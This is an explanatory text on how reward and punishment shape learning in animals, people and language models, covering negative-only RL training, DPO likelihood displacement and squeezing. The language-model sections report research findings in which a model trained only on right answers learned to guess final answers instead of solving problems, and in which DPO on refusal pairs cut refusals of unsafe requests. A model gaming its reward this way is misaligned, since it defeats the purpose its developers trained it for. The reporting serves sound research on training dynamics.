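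Stronger punishment does not always mean faster learning. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908), Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one that gave them a shock. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, a moderate shock worked best, and in the hardest version the best shock was weaker still. One plausible reason is that a frightened mouse inspects the boxes less carefully, but the experiment did not test this. Later textbooks turned the finding into a general law about stress and performance, although the experiment used only two to four mice for most shock strengths.

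### Reward against punishment in people

Experiments with people can match reward and punishment far more closely than Thorndike did. Galea, Mallia and colleagues (2015), in *The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning*, had people shoot a cursor through a target 8 cm away without seeing their own hand. The computer then rotated the cursor's path by 30°, so players had to learn to aim equally far to the other side. One group earned 0 to 4 points a shot depending on accuracy, at a penny a point, and another lost 0 to 4 points. The punishment score for a given shot was always the reward score minus four, so the two scores carried the same information, and both groups finished with about £5 to £7. A third group saw random numbers that they knew meant nothing. Each group had 14 people.

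To measure speed, the researchers fitted a simple model of how a player's estimate of the rotation, $z$, changes from shot $n$ to the next:

$$z_{n+1} = A z_n + B\,(r_n - z_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the true rotation, $A$ is the share of the old estimate that the player retains and $B$ is the learning rate. A player who starts at 0° and has a $B$ of 0.1 corrects by 3° after the first shot. $B$ was higher in the punished group than in either of the others, and the rewarded group learned no faster than the group with random numbers. When the researchers then removed the cursor and the points, the rewarded group kept its new aim best. Both results appeared again in a second version with 22 people and a single target.

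In smaller groups of eight, losing points sped up learning even when no money depended on them, but random losses did not, so the loss had to reflect the shot. Although punished players adapted faster, they did not score better overall. They lost an average of 2.05 points a shot, equivalent to 1.95 on the rewarded players' scale, while rewarded players gained an average of 2.00.

Other laboratories have found the same difference in speed. In a similar rotation task with 60 people, *The effect of combining punishment and reward can transfer to opposite motor learning* (Yin, Gao and Li, 2023) measured how far players had shifted their aim, on average, during the first half of training. The punished group shifted it 13.6° out of the required 30°, the rewarded group 9.0° and a control group 9.2°. A group that could both gain and lose points reached 14.8°, but its score changed twice as much for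 each degree of error, so the combination itself may not have helped. *Punishment Feedback Impairs Memory and Changes Cortical Feedback-Related Potentials During Motor Learning* (2020) also found that people adapted faster under punishment, but they retained less of what they had learned afterwards.

In all these tasks, however, the cursor shows players after every shot how far they missed and on which side. Punishment usually leaves the learner to work out what to do instead, but here players can see how to correct their aim. The losses only give them a reason to pay attention to that feedback.

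This pattern does not hold for all skills. Steel, Silson and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of reward and punishment on skill learning depends on task demands*, trained 72 people either to press four buttons in a repeating 12-step order or to squeeze a sensor so that a cursor followed a moving target. The threat of losing money made people press buttons faster than a control group, but not significantly faster than people working for a reward. In the squeezing task, the punished group improved less than the rewarded group but did just as well an hour later, with no money at stake, so the threat had probably harmed performance more than learning. Neither reward nor punishment improved retention after an hour, a day or two, or 30 days. Galea and colleagues had tested retention only within minutes, which may be why they found an advantage for reward.

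Punishment doesn't always speed up practice either. In *Interactive effects of incentive value and valence on the performance of discrete action sequences*, Adkins, Gary and Lee (2021) paid or fined people up to $30 as they practiced typing short sequences of keys. Large rewards, but not large fines, made people type faster than an unpaid group. The next day, with no money at stake, people slowed down most on the sequences that had carried large rewards. Adkins and colleagues could not tell whether people had lost some of the skill or just the motivation.

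The ranking can also reverse as training goes on. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing*, had 48 beginners bounce a ball on a paddle as often as they could in 30 seconds. The average numbers of bounces were:

| | Rewarded | Punished | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, day 1 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Training, day 2 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
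| Training, day 3 | 32.1 | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Test without points, end of day 3 | 75.9 | 25.9 | 46.1 |

On the first day, the punished group was significantly ahead of the rewarded and control groups. On the third day, the rewarded group's lead in training was significant only over the control group, but in the final test the rewarded group clearly beat both other groups. It also did best with the left hand, which nobody had trained.

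The scoring may explain some of the early lead, because getting past ten bounces was worth 5 points to a rewarded player and 10 to a punished one, and most beginners started close to ten. But it cannot explain the final test, in which the punished group had barely improved since the first day, so the first day's training alone would have led a coach to choose the less effective method.

The difference in accuracy between learning from reward and learning from punishment can disappear when there are only two options. Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors in humans*, tested 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In some pairs of symbols, one symbol won a euro 75% of the time and the other 25%. In other pairs, one symbol lost a euro 75% of the time and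 the other 25%. Patients chose correctly 71.4% of the time when they could win and 71.5% when they could lose, but they took 1,092 milliseconds to choose when they could lose and 700 when they could win. With only two options, learning that one is bad means learning that the other is better, so the arithmetic in the previous section would predict equal accuracy.

### People who miss the cause

Group averages hide large differences between people. In a game devised for *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021), players click on two planets. Each click has a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet also have a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which takes a fifth of the player's points six seconds after it appears. Clicks on the other planet attract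 only harmless ships.

After nine minutes of this, 43 of the 135 players strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 still clicked on both, although they disliked the attacks as much as the 43 did and did not value the rewards more. They also knew which ship led to attacks and clicked less while it was on the screen, but they hadn't worked out which planet brought it. People, like rats, can therefore learn to fear a signal without learning which of their own actions produces it. An earlier study by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection, not aversion insensitivity or reward dominance*, traced punishment insensitivity in rats to the same failure.

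In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) report three further experiments, in which they told 404 players after the nine minutes what caused the losses. Players had to pass a quiz on the explanation before continuing. Before the explanation, 104 players were already avoiding the pirate planet. Another 191 began to avoid it afterwards, and 109 kept clicking it. A few sentences of explanation therefore changed the behaviour of nearly half the players after repeated losses had failed to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment works only by gradually weakening a habit. The 109 who kept clicking are more puzzling, since many of them went back to blaming the wrong planet after passing the quiz.

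How often the punishment came mattered more than how large it was. In one of these experiments, each click on the bad planet carried either a 10% chance of losing 40% of the player's points or a 40% chance of losing 10%. The expected loss was the same, but players avoided the planet more when losses were small and frequent. Explaining the cause of the attacks also helped less when they were rare. *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent but not rare*, which tested 195 people, found that giving the explanation before any attack did not solve this.

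The three types of player do not seem to be unique to Australian students. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment sensitivity*, found them among 267 people from 24 countries. Medianet (2025) reports that 26% learned from punishment, 47% learned once they had the explanation, and 27% learned from neither. When 128 of the 267 played again six months later, their earlier type predicted how they behaved. It is doubtful that type predicts anything outside the game. Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task*, reproduced the three types but found no link to psychiatric symptoms or personality measures.

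### The dispute over shock collars

A trainer who uses a shock collar can't tell the dog why it is being shocked, so the dog has to work it out. Johnson and Wynne's lure-chasing experiment made this about as easy as possible, because the shock came at the moment of one clearly defined act. The shocked dogs soon stopped chasing the lure. They yelped, but Johnson and Wynne saw no other clear sign of distress. Bastos and colleagues' objection to the food training limits what the comparison with shocks shows about reward, but it doesn't cast doubt on how fast the shocks worked.

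Reward does much better when the goal is an act the trainer can name. In the British collar study whose groups trained in different seasons, the reward-focused group obeyed "come" and "sit" after a single command more often than the collar group, and responded faster. The collar manufacturers' association had nominated the trainers who used the collars, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Jonathan Cooper and colleagues had reported in 2014 that 92% of owners across the same project's three groups said their dog's problem had improved, with no significant difference between methods. They also reported that the collar dogs were more tense and yawned more during training.

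Supporters of collars can fairly reply that obeying "come" in a training field is easier than breaking off a chase at full speed. None of these studies included demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, although dogs can learn some acts by imitation.

The welfare evidence is also confounded. Ana Catarina Vieira de Castro and colleagues (2020) compared 92 pet dogs from Portuguese training schools and found more stress behaviour and a larger rise in the stress hormone cortisol among dogs whose schools relied on unpleasant methods. But owners had chosen the schools, and the unpleasant methods included jerks on the lead as well as shocks, so the study can't isolate the effect of shock collars.

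A smaller experiment by Esther Schalke and colleagues (2007) suggests that shocks are less stressful when a dog can tell what causes them. They divided 14 beagles into three groups. One group got a shock for touching a moving rabbit dummy, another for ignoring a command to come back while hunting, and the third at random. Cortisol rose most in the dogs shocked at random, less in those that ignored the command, and not significantly in those that touched the dummy. An owner who presses the button a few seconds late may be giving shocks that are closer to random.

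## Training language models on right answers only or wrong answers only

Researchers can calculate exactly what a single punishment changes in a language model, which they can't do for a shock given to a dog. They can also remove all the rewards or all the punishments from a training run while keeping the rest the same. The results of these experiments seem to conflict, since some models learned mathematics almost as well from their errors alone as from full training, while others learned nothing that way. The difference seems to depend mostly on how often the model answered correctly before training, and the arithmetic of a single update may explain why.

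### What one update does

Imagine a model that answers a question with a single token. It computes a score $z_v$ for every possible answer $v$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To punish an answer $y$, training changes every score in the direction that lowers $p(y)$, by an amount proportional to that score's influence on $p(y)$. The score of $y$ itself falls. The other scores rise, because they are part of the sum below the line, and a larger sum makes $p(y)$ smaller. Differentiating the fraction gives the size of each change, as Zhu and colleagues show:

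$$\Delta z_y \propto -p(y)\,(1-p(y)), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto +p(v)\,p(y)\ \text{ for every other answer } v$$

A reward for $y$ reverses both signs.

Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right answer with probability 0.3 and some other wrong answer with probability 0.1. Punishing the common wrong answer changes its score by −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. The right answer's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the other answer's by 0.06. Now suppose the right answer starts at 0.01 and the other wrong answer at 0.39. The same punishment raises the right answer's score by only 0.006, and the other's by 0.234. Adding these changes to the scores gives the following probabilities (real updates are much smaller):

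| | Right answer fairly likely: before | after | Right answer rare: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished wrong answer | 60% | 50.4% | 60% | 48.4% |
| Right answer | 30% | 38.3% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Other wrong answer | 10% | 11.3% | 39% | 50.6% |

Punishing a wrong answer doesn't show the model which of the remaining answers is right, so the freed probability goes to the answers the model already favored. The right answer gets most of it if it was already fairly likely, but if it was rare, the model mostly switches to another wrong answer. The model would eventually find the right answer among three candidates by elimination, but with thousands of wrong candidates this could take as long as trying the buttons on the earlier 100-button panel one by one, or much longer.

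When the right answer is rare, rewarding it once raises its probability far more than punishing a wrong answer once. The formulas average over many attempts, and they contain the factor $p(y)$ because the model gives the answer $y$ in only that share of them. Dividing by $p(y)$ gives the effect of a single occurrence. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly does so on average once in 100 attempts, but rewarding that one answer raises its score by 0.99 and lowers the scores of the other two, which takes its probability from 1% to 4.3%. Punishing one occurrence of the common wrong answer raises the right answer's probability only from 1% to 1.02%.

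However, rewarding one right answer makes all other answers less likely, including other right ones, so a model rewarded for solving a problem one way may stop using other ways that work.

In these experiments, every token of an answer gets the same +1 or −1, so punishing a wrong solution also affects its sound steps and ordinary grammar. Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor $1-p(y)$ limits the damage, because scores barely change for tokens the model was almost certain to write.

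### Learning mathematics from errors

Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One copy learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. Two more learned from both, using the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a competition with harder problems than MATH.

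| | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, negative-only training came within a point of the best full method on the first attempt. It also kept the model's answers diverse. With 256 attempts, the model still solved as many problems as before training, while the positive-only copy scored almost 6 points lower. The AIME gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

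The model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems on its first attempt, so errors were rarer than correct answers and, by the calculation in the earlier section, more informative. Training only on wrong answers also slows down by itself, because once the model stops making an error, there is nothing left to penalize. Rewards, however, keep concentrating probability on answers the model already gives.

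In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. They trained it with long reasoning switched off. Negative-only training raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the model reaches with long reasoning switched on. GRPO raised the score to 93.9%, and positive-only training did not improve it. Negative-only training apparently brought out an ability that the model already had.

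Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of negative-only training. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by also rewarding right answers, at one tenth the weight of the punishments. On MATH, this mixture matched PPO's 76.6% on the first attempt and still reached 96.7% with 256 attempts.

### When right answers are rare

Both of these models were already good at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison on tasks that models find harder. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 300 steps, either on mathematics or on SynLogic, a collection of artificial logic puzzles. The percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, and on the puzzles were:

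| | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

In mathematics, Qwen improved almost as much from training on only right answers or only wrong answers as from training on both. On the puzzles, training on only wrong answers produced no improvement, as expected for a model that is right 1.5% of the time. Training on only right answers raised the score by more than 23 points, even though there were few right answers to learn from.

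Wrong answers to the puzzles did help when added to the right ones, raising Qwen's score from 24.8% to 42.6%. Some of that gain may come from training on more answers. But it also makes sense that punishments become useful once rewards have made the right answers likely enough to receive the probability taken from the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already familiar with the task. They classify mathematics as unfamiliar to Llama, but the model learned slightly more mathematics from wrong answers than from right ones, which does not quite fit their conclusion. Before training, Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems and less than 1% of the puzzles, so a model's initial success rate may predict whether negative-only training works better than classifying tasks as familiar or unfamiliar does.

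Another possible explanation is that Qwen had memorised the mathematics test. When Wu and colleagues showed it the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. Punishing errors might then only help it recall memorised solutions. But negative-only training also helped on the Operation reasoning problems, which neither model could complete from memory. Llama's score on these rose from 60.4% to 67.2% with wrong answers only, 69.2% with right answers only and 76.0% with both. So negative-only training can help without memorisation, although here it produced less than half the gain of training on both.

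Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more sceptical of training on only right or only wrong answers. Training a Qwen2.5 mathematics model on either kind alone raised its training score, but by less than training on both. Either kind alone made a different model worse, one that had already learned to reason by copying a stronger model's solutions.

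A third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had no such preparation and failed most strikingly. When it learned only from right answers, it began to guess the final answer without working through the problem. A correct guess earns the same reward as a correct solution, so the training rewards guessing, which defeats its purpose. When the model learned only from wrong answers, it began writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that each punishment takes probability away from likely tokens, so if the model keeps failing, plausible continuations lose probability one after another until irrelevant tokens have a real chance of appearing.

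Even so, when the model that had copied solutions learned only from wrong answers, it scored lower on the training problems but higher on problems held back for testing than when it learned only from right answers. Its answers also became longer and contained more word sequences that it had not produced before, while rewards made them shorter and more repetitive.

Tang and colleagues tried different weights for rewards and punishments on the Qwen2.5 mathematics model and got the best results on the held-back problems when rewards had half the weight of punishments. Zhu and colleagues had given rewards a tenth of the weight of punishments. Neither experiment shows that weighting punishments more heavily than rewards would suit a model that rarely gets an answer right.

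### Training a second model on wrong answers

A wrong answer can also teach in a more roundabout way. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another copy on wrong ones. The second copy learned by imitation to produce wrong answers, and nobody punished it. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice question, a program then calculated for each option $a$ to question $q$

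$$\log p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

and chose the option with the highest result.

One question in the material asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and "salt water" is a plausible mistake. Suppose the copy trained on right answers gives "table salt" a log probability of −2.0 and "salt water" −1.8, so on its own it would choose "salt water". If the copy trained on wrong answers gives them −2.6 and −1.2, subtracting its values from the first copy's leaves +0.6 for "table salt" and −0.6 for "salt water", so "table salt" is chosen.

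The language model Mistral-7B answered 60% of school science test questions correctly before fine-tuning. Training on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%. Subtracting the scores of a copy trained on an equal number of wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the increase came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one.

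The right answers were almost unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret subtracted the same scores from those of the original model, accuracy followed a similar curve. Results were similar with two other models and on a test of everyday common sense. Training on right answers alone raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the common-sense test from 83% to 85%, while training on both right and wrong answers raised it to 96%.

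These numbers are strong evidence that wrong answers are sample-efficient training data, but only for tasks where the model scores options that somebody else has written. The method cannot easily be used to generate answers, and recognising "salt water" as a typical mistake is easier than explaining what a compound is.

To test how much plausibility matters, Hamdan and Yuret compared three sources of wrong answers:

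- another option from the same question, such as "salt water"
- a wrong answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano"

The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped, which agrees with Winston's work on near misses. But even the unrelated text, which can hardly have taught the model anything about compounds, brought accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from right answers alone. Perhaps the subtraction cancels whatever makes a phrase likely regardless of the question, such as common wording, so that the connection between question and answer matters more.

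Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain much of the missing science, so the original model must already have had the knowledge. They also found that the copy trained on wrong answers gave less probability to right answers, although it had never seen any during fine-tuning, which supports their argument. But this copy may instead have learned to detect a style typical of test writers' wrong options. Testing it on questions with wrong options from a different source would help to settle this.

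Training a model to imitate wrong answers can help even without a subtraction, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment. But their examples were long solutions that could contain many sound steps. The answer "salt water" contains only the mistake, so a model that learned to copy it and then answered directly would get worse.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as "yes" in place of "Yes". They showed that the probability can also move to the opposite answer.

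In their simplest experiment, a model read a statement and replied with one word whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred word, and then used DPO on a single prompt. These are averages over ten prompts, with the lowest probability that the preferred word reached during training:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Opposite or different words that gained |
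|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Earlier researchers had blamed the effect on the size of the dataset, the limited capacity of the model or the length of the answers. None of these can fully explain the effect if it appears with one prompt, one-word answers and a model with eight billion parameters.

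The same thing happened in training meant to make models safer. Razin and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests. Another model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe requests, down from 74.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Both models also refused less often on requests held back from training.

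Developers often have to balance safety against helpfulness, since a model can refuse too much, but here refusal was the only goal. The problem came from the answer pairs, because for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and the training punished one for being slightly worse than the other. The model had written all these answers itself, which shows that learning from its own answers does not prevent the problem.

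Razin and colleagues explain the effect by looking at how a model computes its scores. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and has another list $W_v$ for every token $v$. To get a token's score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on a pair of one-word answers $y^+$ and $y^-$ shifts $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the score of any token $v$ in proportion to

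$$W_v \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

Suppose that one number in each list measures disagreement, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts this number in the hidden embedding by 2 − 3 = −1. Through this number alone, the score of "Never" falls by 3, "No" falls by 2, and "Yes" rises by 2. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, because the model has become less likely to disagree at all.

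For longer answers, the effect also depends on the hidden embeddings that the model produces as it reads each answer. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these embeddings for the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure their similarity with the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

They divided two large preference datasets into groups by this score and trained models on each group. In groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely, as intended. But as the scores rose, the preferred answers became less likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

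The most damaging pairs here are the most similar, which is compatible with the value of near misses because a useful near miss differs from the right example in a feature that matters. Two refusals usually differ only in wording, so comparing them gives little information about whether to refuse. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in the feature that matters, and such pairs tended to have lower CHES scores. Hamdan and Yuret also kept right and wrong answers in separate copies of the model, so training on one kind could not affect the copy trained on the other.

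### The dispute over squeezing

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had proposed a different cause, the squeezing effect. Training a model against an answer mainly raises the probability of the answer that was already most likely, and can lower the probability of all the others, including the preferred one.

The update formulas show how this can happen. DPO works with the logarithms of probabilities, so the push on a rejected answer does not shrink as the answer becomes rare. It lowers the rejected answer's score by $1-p(y)$ and raises every other score by $p(v)$. Take a model that gives its favourite answer 80% of the time, the preferred answer 15%, a third answer 4% and the rejected answer 1%:

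| | Before | After the push against the rejected answer | After both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | 89.0% | 63.9% |
| Preferred | 15% | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| Third answer | 4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The rejected answer had a probability of only 1%, yet training against it lowered the preferred answer's probability by more than 6 percentage points. Such a drop is most likely when the model was already unlikely to give the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) calls these rejected answers easy negatives and attributes the effect to training that still pushes too strongly against them.

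The last column of the table shows Razin and colleagues' objection. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which lowers the favourite's score by 0.80. This exactly cancels the rise from the push against the rejected answer, and the preferred answer gains. Razin and colleagues report a proof that the preferred answer can never become less likely in the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding. So squeezing alone cannot produce displacement in that model, and an explanation has to include the changes in the hidden embedding.

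The experiment with "No" and "Never" also counts against squeezing as a complete explanation. OLMo-1B initially gave "No" an average probability of 0.85, so the preferred word was already the most likely. Squeezing should have raised its probability further, but the probability of "Yes" rose instead.

In other settings, probability does move to the model's own top answer, as Ren and Sutherland would expect. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked several versions of preferred and rejected programs during DPO, and all of them became less likely while the model's top answer became more likely. Longer answers differ from the one-token case because the preferred and rejected answers soon diverge. The upward push on one and the downward push on the other then apply in different contexts and need not cancel. Squeezing may therefore contribute when the model would rarely give the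 preferred answer, while similar embeddings explain why a model can lose an answer it already favoured. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in ordinary training.

Many later papers use the two names interchangeably. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, does so and attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where training against rejected answers quickly enlarges the model's errors.

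Ren and Sutherland's account and Razin and colleagues' theory both describe individual moments in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn that combining such descriptions may not describe a whole run. They collected the answers a model gave at the end of training, then calculated whether the updates from preferred or rejected answers at each earlier stage would make those final answers more likely.

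When models learned only from unwanted answers, the punishments steadily moved them towards their final answers. In DPO, on questions like those in training, the preferred answers contributed most of the movement towards the final answers. On related questions from another collection, the push against rejected answers at first moved models away from their final answers, but later contributed most of the movement towards them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why DPO often carries over to new tasks better than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

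In PPO and GRPO, the punishments pushed the model away from the final answers throughout training, while the rewards pushed it towards them. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that punishments keep a model's answers diverse, but it doesn't show that the alternative answers were any better.

### Preventing the damage

The most direct remedy is to choose better pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety data with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting for answer length. DPO then made the models refuse unsafe requests more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with larger shares the refusal rate fell again. Training on pairs of human-labelled answers from a wider range of models also avoided displacement.

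Developers can also add an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more. The term in effect adds a demonstration to the comparison.

Other remedies weaken or redirect the push against the rejected answer. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the answers to weaken it. Sharpness-aware minimization favours parameter values at which small changes barely affect the loss, which counteracts the directions where the loss is steep. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

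Wang and colleagues instead change the balance over time. Their version of DPO starts with preferred answers only and gradually moves to rejected answers only. In one version of GRPO, they strengthen the punishments as the model solves more problems completely. Both did better than the standard methods in their tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite order for reinforcement learning, with a warm-up on wrong answers only, but their models already solved most of the problems.

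Some models do not need these precautions. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, a task where many answers are acceptable and displacement usually does no harm. In mathematics, only a few answers are right, so probability that leaves the preferred answer will almost always go to a wrong one.

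## Why punished behaviour returns when the setting changes

Training a model against a wrong answer makes it less likely to give that answer, and shocking a rat for pressing a lever makes it press less, but both may still know what they knew before. A rat that stops pressing may have forgotten that the lever brings food, or it may still know this and have learned something new that suppresses the pressing. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. The pressing can return when the rat moves to another box, when time passes, or when the shocks stop.

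### Rewarded in one box, punished in another

In 2015 Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers reported that rats resumed pressing a lever for food after they left the box in which pressing had brought shocks. Researchers in Bouton's laboratory later repeated the procedure with 32 rats and added a comparison with extinction:

1. For six days, each rat pressed a lever in box A, where a press earned a food pellet about every 30 seconds.
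2. For the next four days, the lever was in box B, which had a different smell, wall pattern and floor. Twelve rats could still earn food there, but about every 90 seconds a press also brought a half-second shock to the feet. Another twelve earned food too, and each got a shock whenever a partner in the punished group did, whatever it was doing itself. The other eight got neither food nor shocks.
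3. On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes in each box with the lever but no food or shocks.

Each day the rats also spent equal time in the other box without a lever, so neither box was unfamiliar at the test.

The punished rats and the extinction rats both pressed more in box A than in box B, and the difference was about the same size in both groups. By the fourth day, punishment had suppressed pressing more than extinction had, so the amount of suppression in one box did not reliably predict behaviour in the other. But the comparison included only 20 rats, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

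Twelve other rats received as many shocks in box B as the punished rats, but their shocks did not depend on their own presses. By the fourth day they were pressing at their old rate, equally in both boxes. Fear of the box therefore cannot explain the result, and the punished rats must have learned something about pressing.

Another of Bouton and Schepers' experiments showed that rats learn not to perform a particular act in a particular place. Rats learned one act in box A and got shocks for it in box B, and learned a second act in box B and got shocks for it in box A, so the two boxes had the same history of food and shocks. At the test, each act returned only in the box where the rats had learned it. Punished pressing also returned in a third box, where the rats had received neither food nor shocks for it, so leaving the place of punishment is enough for the behaviour to return.

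Renewed behaviour is usually weaker than the original. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied renewal after extinction using a row of five levers. Only the middle lever had earned milk. In their first session back in the original box, the six rats pressed that lever at 5% to 25% of their earlier rate. Most also spread their presses over the five levers much as they had during training. After two sessions without milk, the pressing had almost stopped again.

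Rats that press a lever for alcohol or cocaine relapse in the same way after punishment. But *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) shows that similar behaviour can have different causes in the brain. Temporarily switching off the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, reduced relapse to cocaine after extinction but increased it after punishment. Switching off the lateral hypothalamus reduced relapse to alcohol after either treatment.

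### How a setting protects old learning

A short calculation shows how an old association can survive even when the behaviour it produced has disappeared. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, apply it to an animal that fears a tone because the tone used to come before a shock. Every cue $i$, including the box itself, has a weight $w_i$. The animal's expectation of a shock, $\hat y$, is the sum of the weights of the cues present, or zero if the sum is negative. After each event, the weight of every cue present changes as follows:

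$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda\,(y - \hat y)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a shock came and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate.

Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 and the experimenter now plays it without shocks in a new box, which has a weight of 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first harmless tone lowers both weights by 0.3, to 0.7 and −0.3. The animal now expects a shock with a strength of only 0.4, so the next tone lowers both weights by 0.12. This continues until the tone has a weight of 0.5 and the box −0.5. The animal then expects no shock, so its fear is gone and learning stops. But the tone still has half its original weight, so in a third box with a weight of 0 the animal again expects a shock, with a strength of 0.5.

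Paskewitz and colleagues also let negative weights shrink over time. If the box's weight moves from −0.5 to −0.3 during a week away, some fear returns in the same box. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, and it occurs after punishment too. Bouton's laboratory left 15 rats in their home cages for a week after punishment or extinction, and pressing recovered by a similar amount in both groups.

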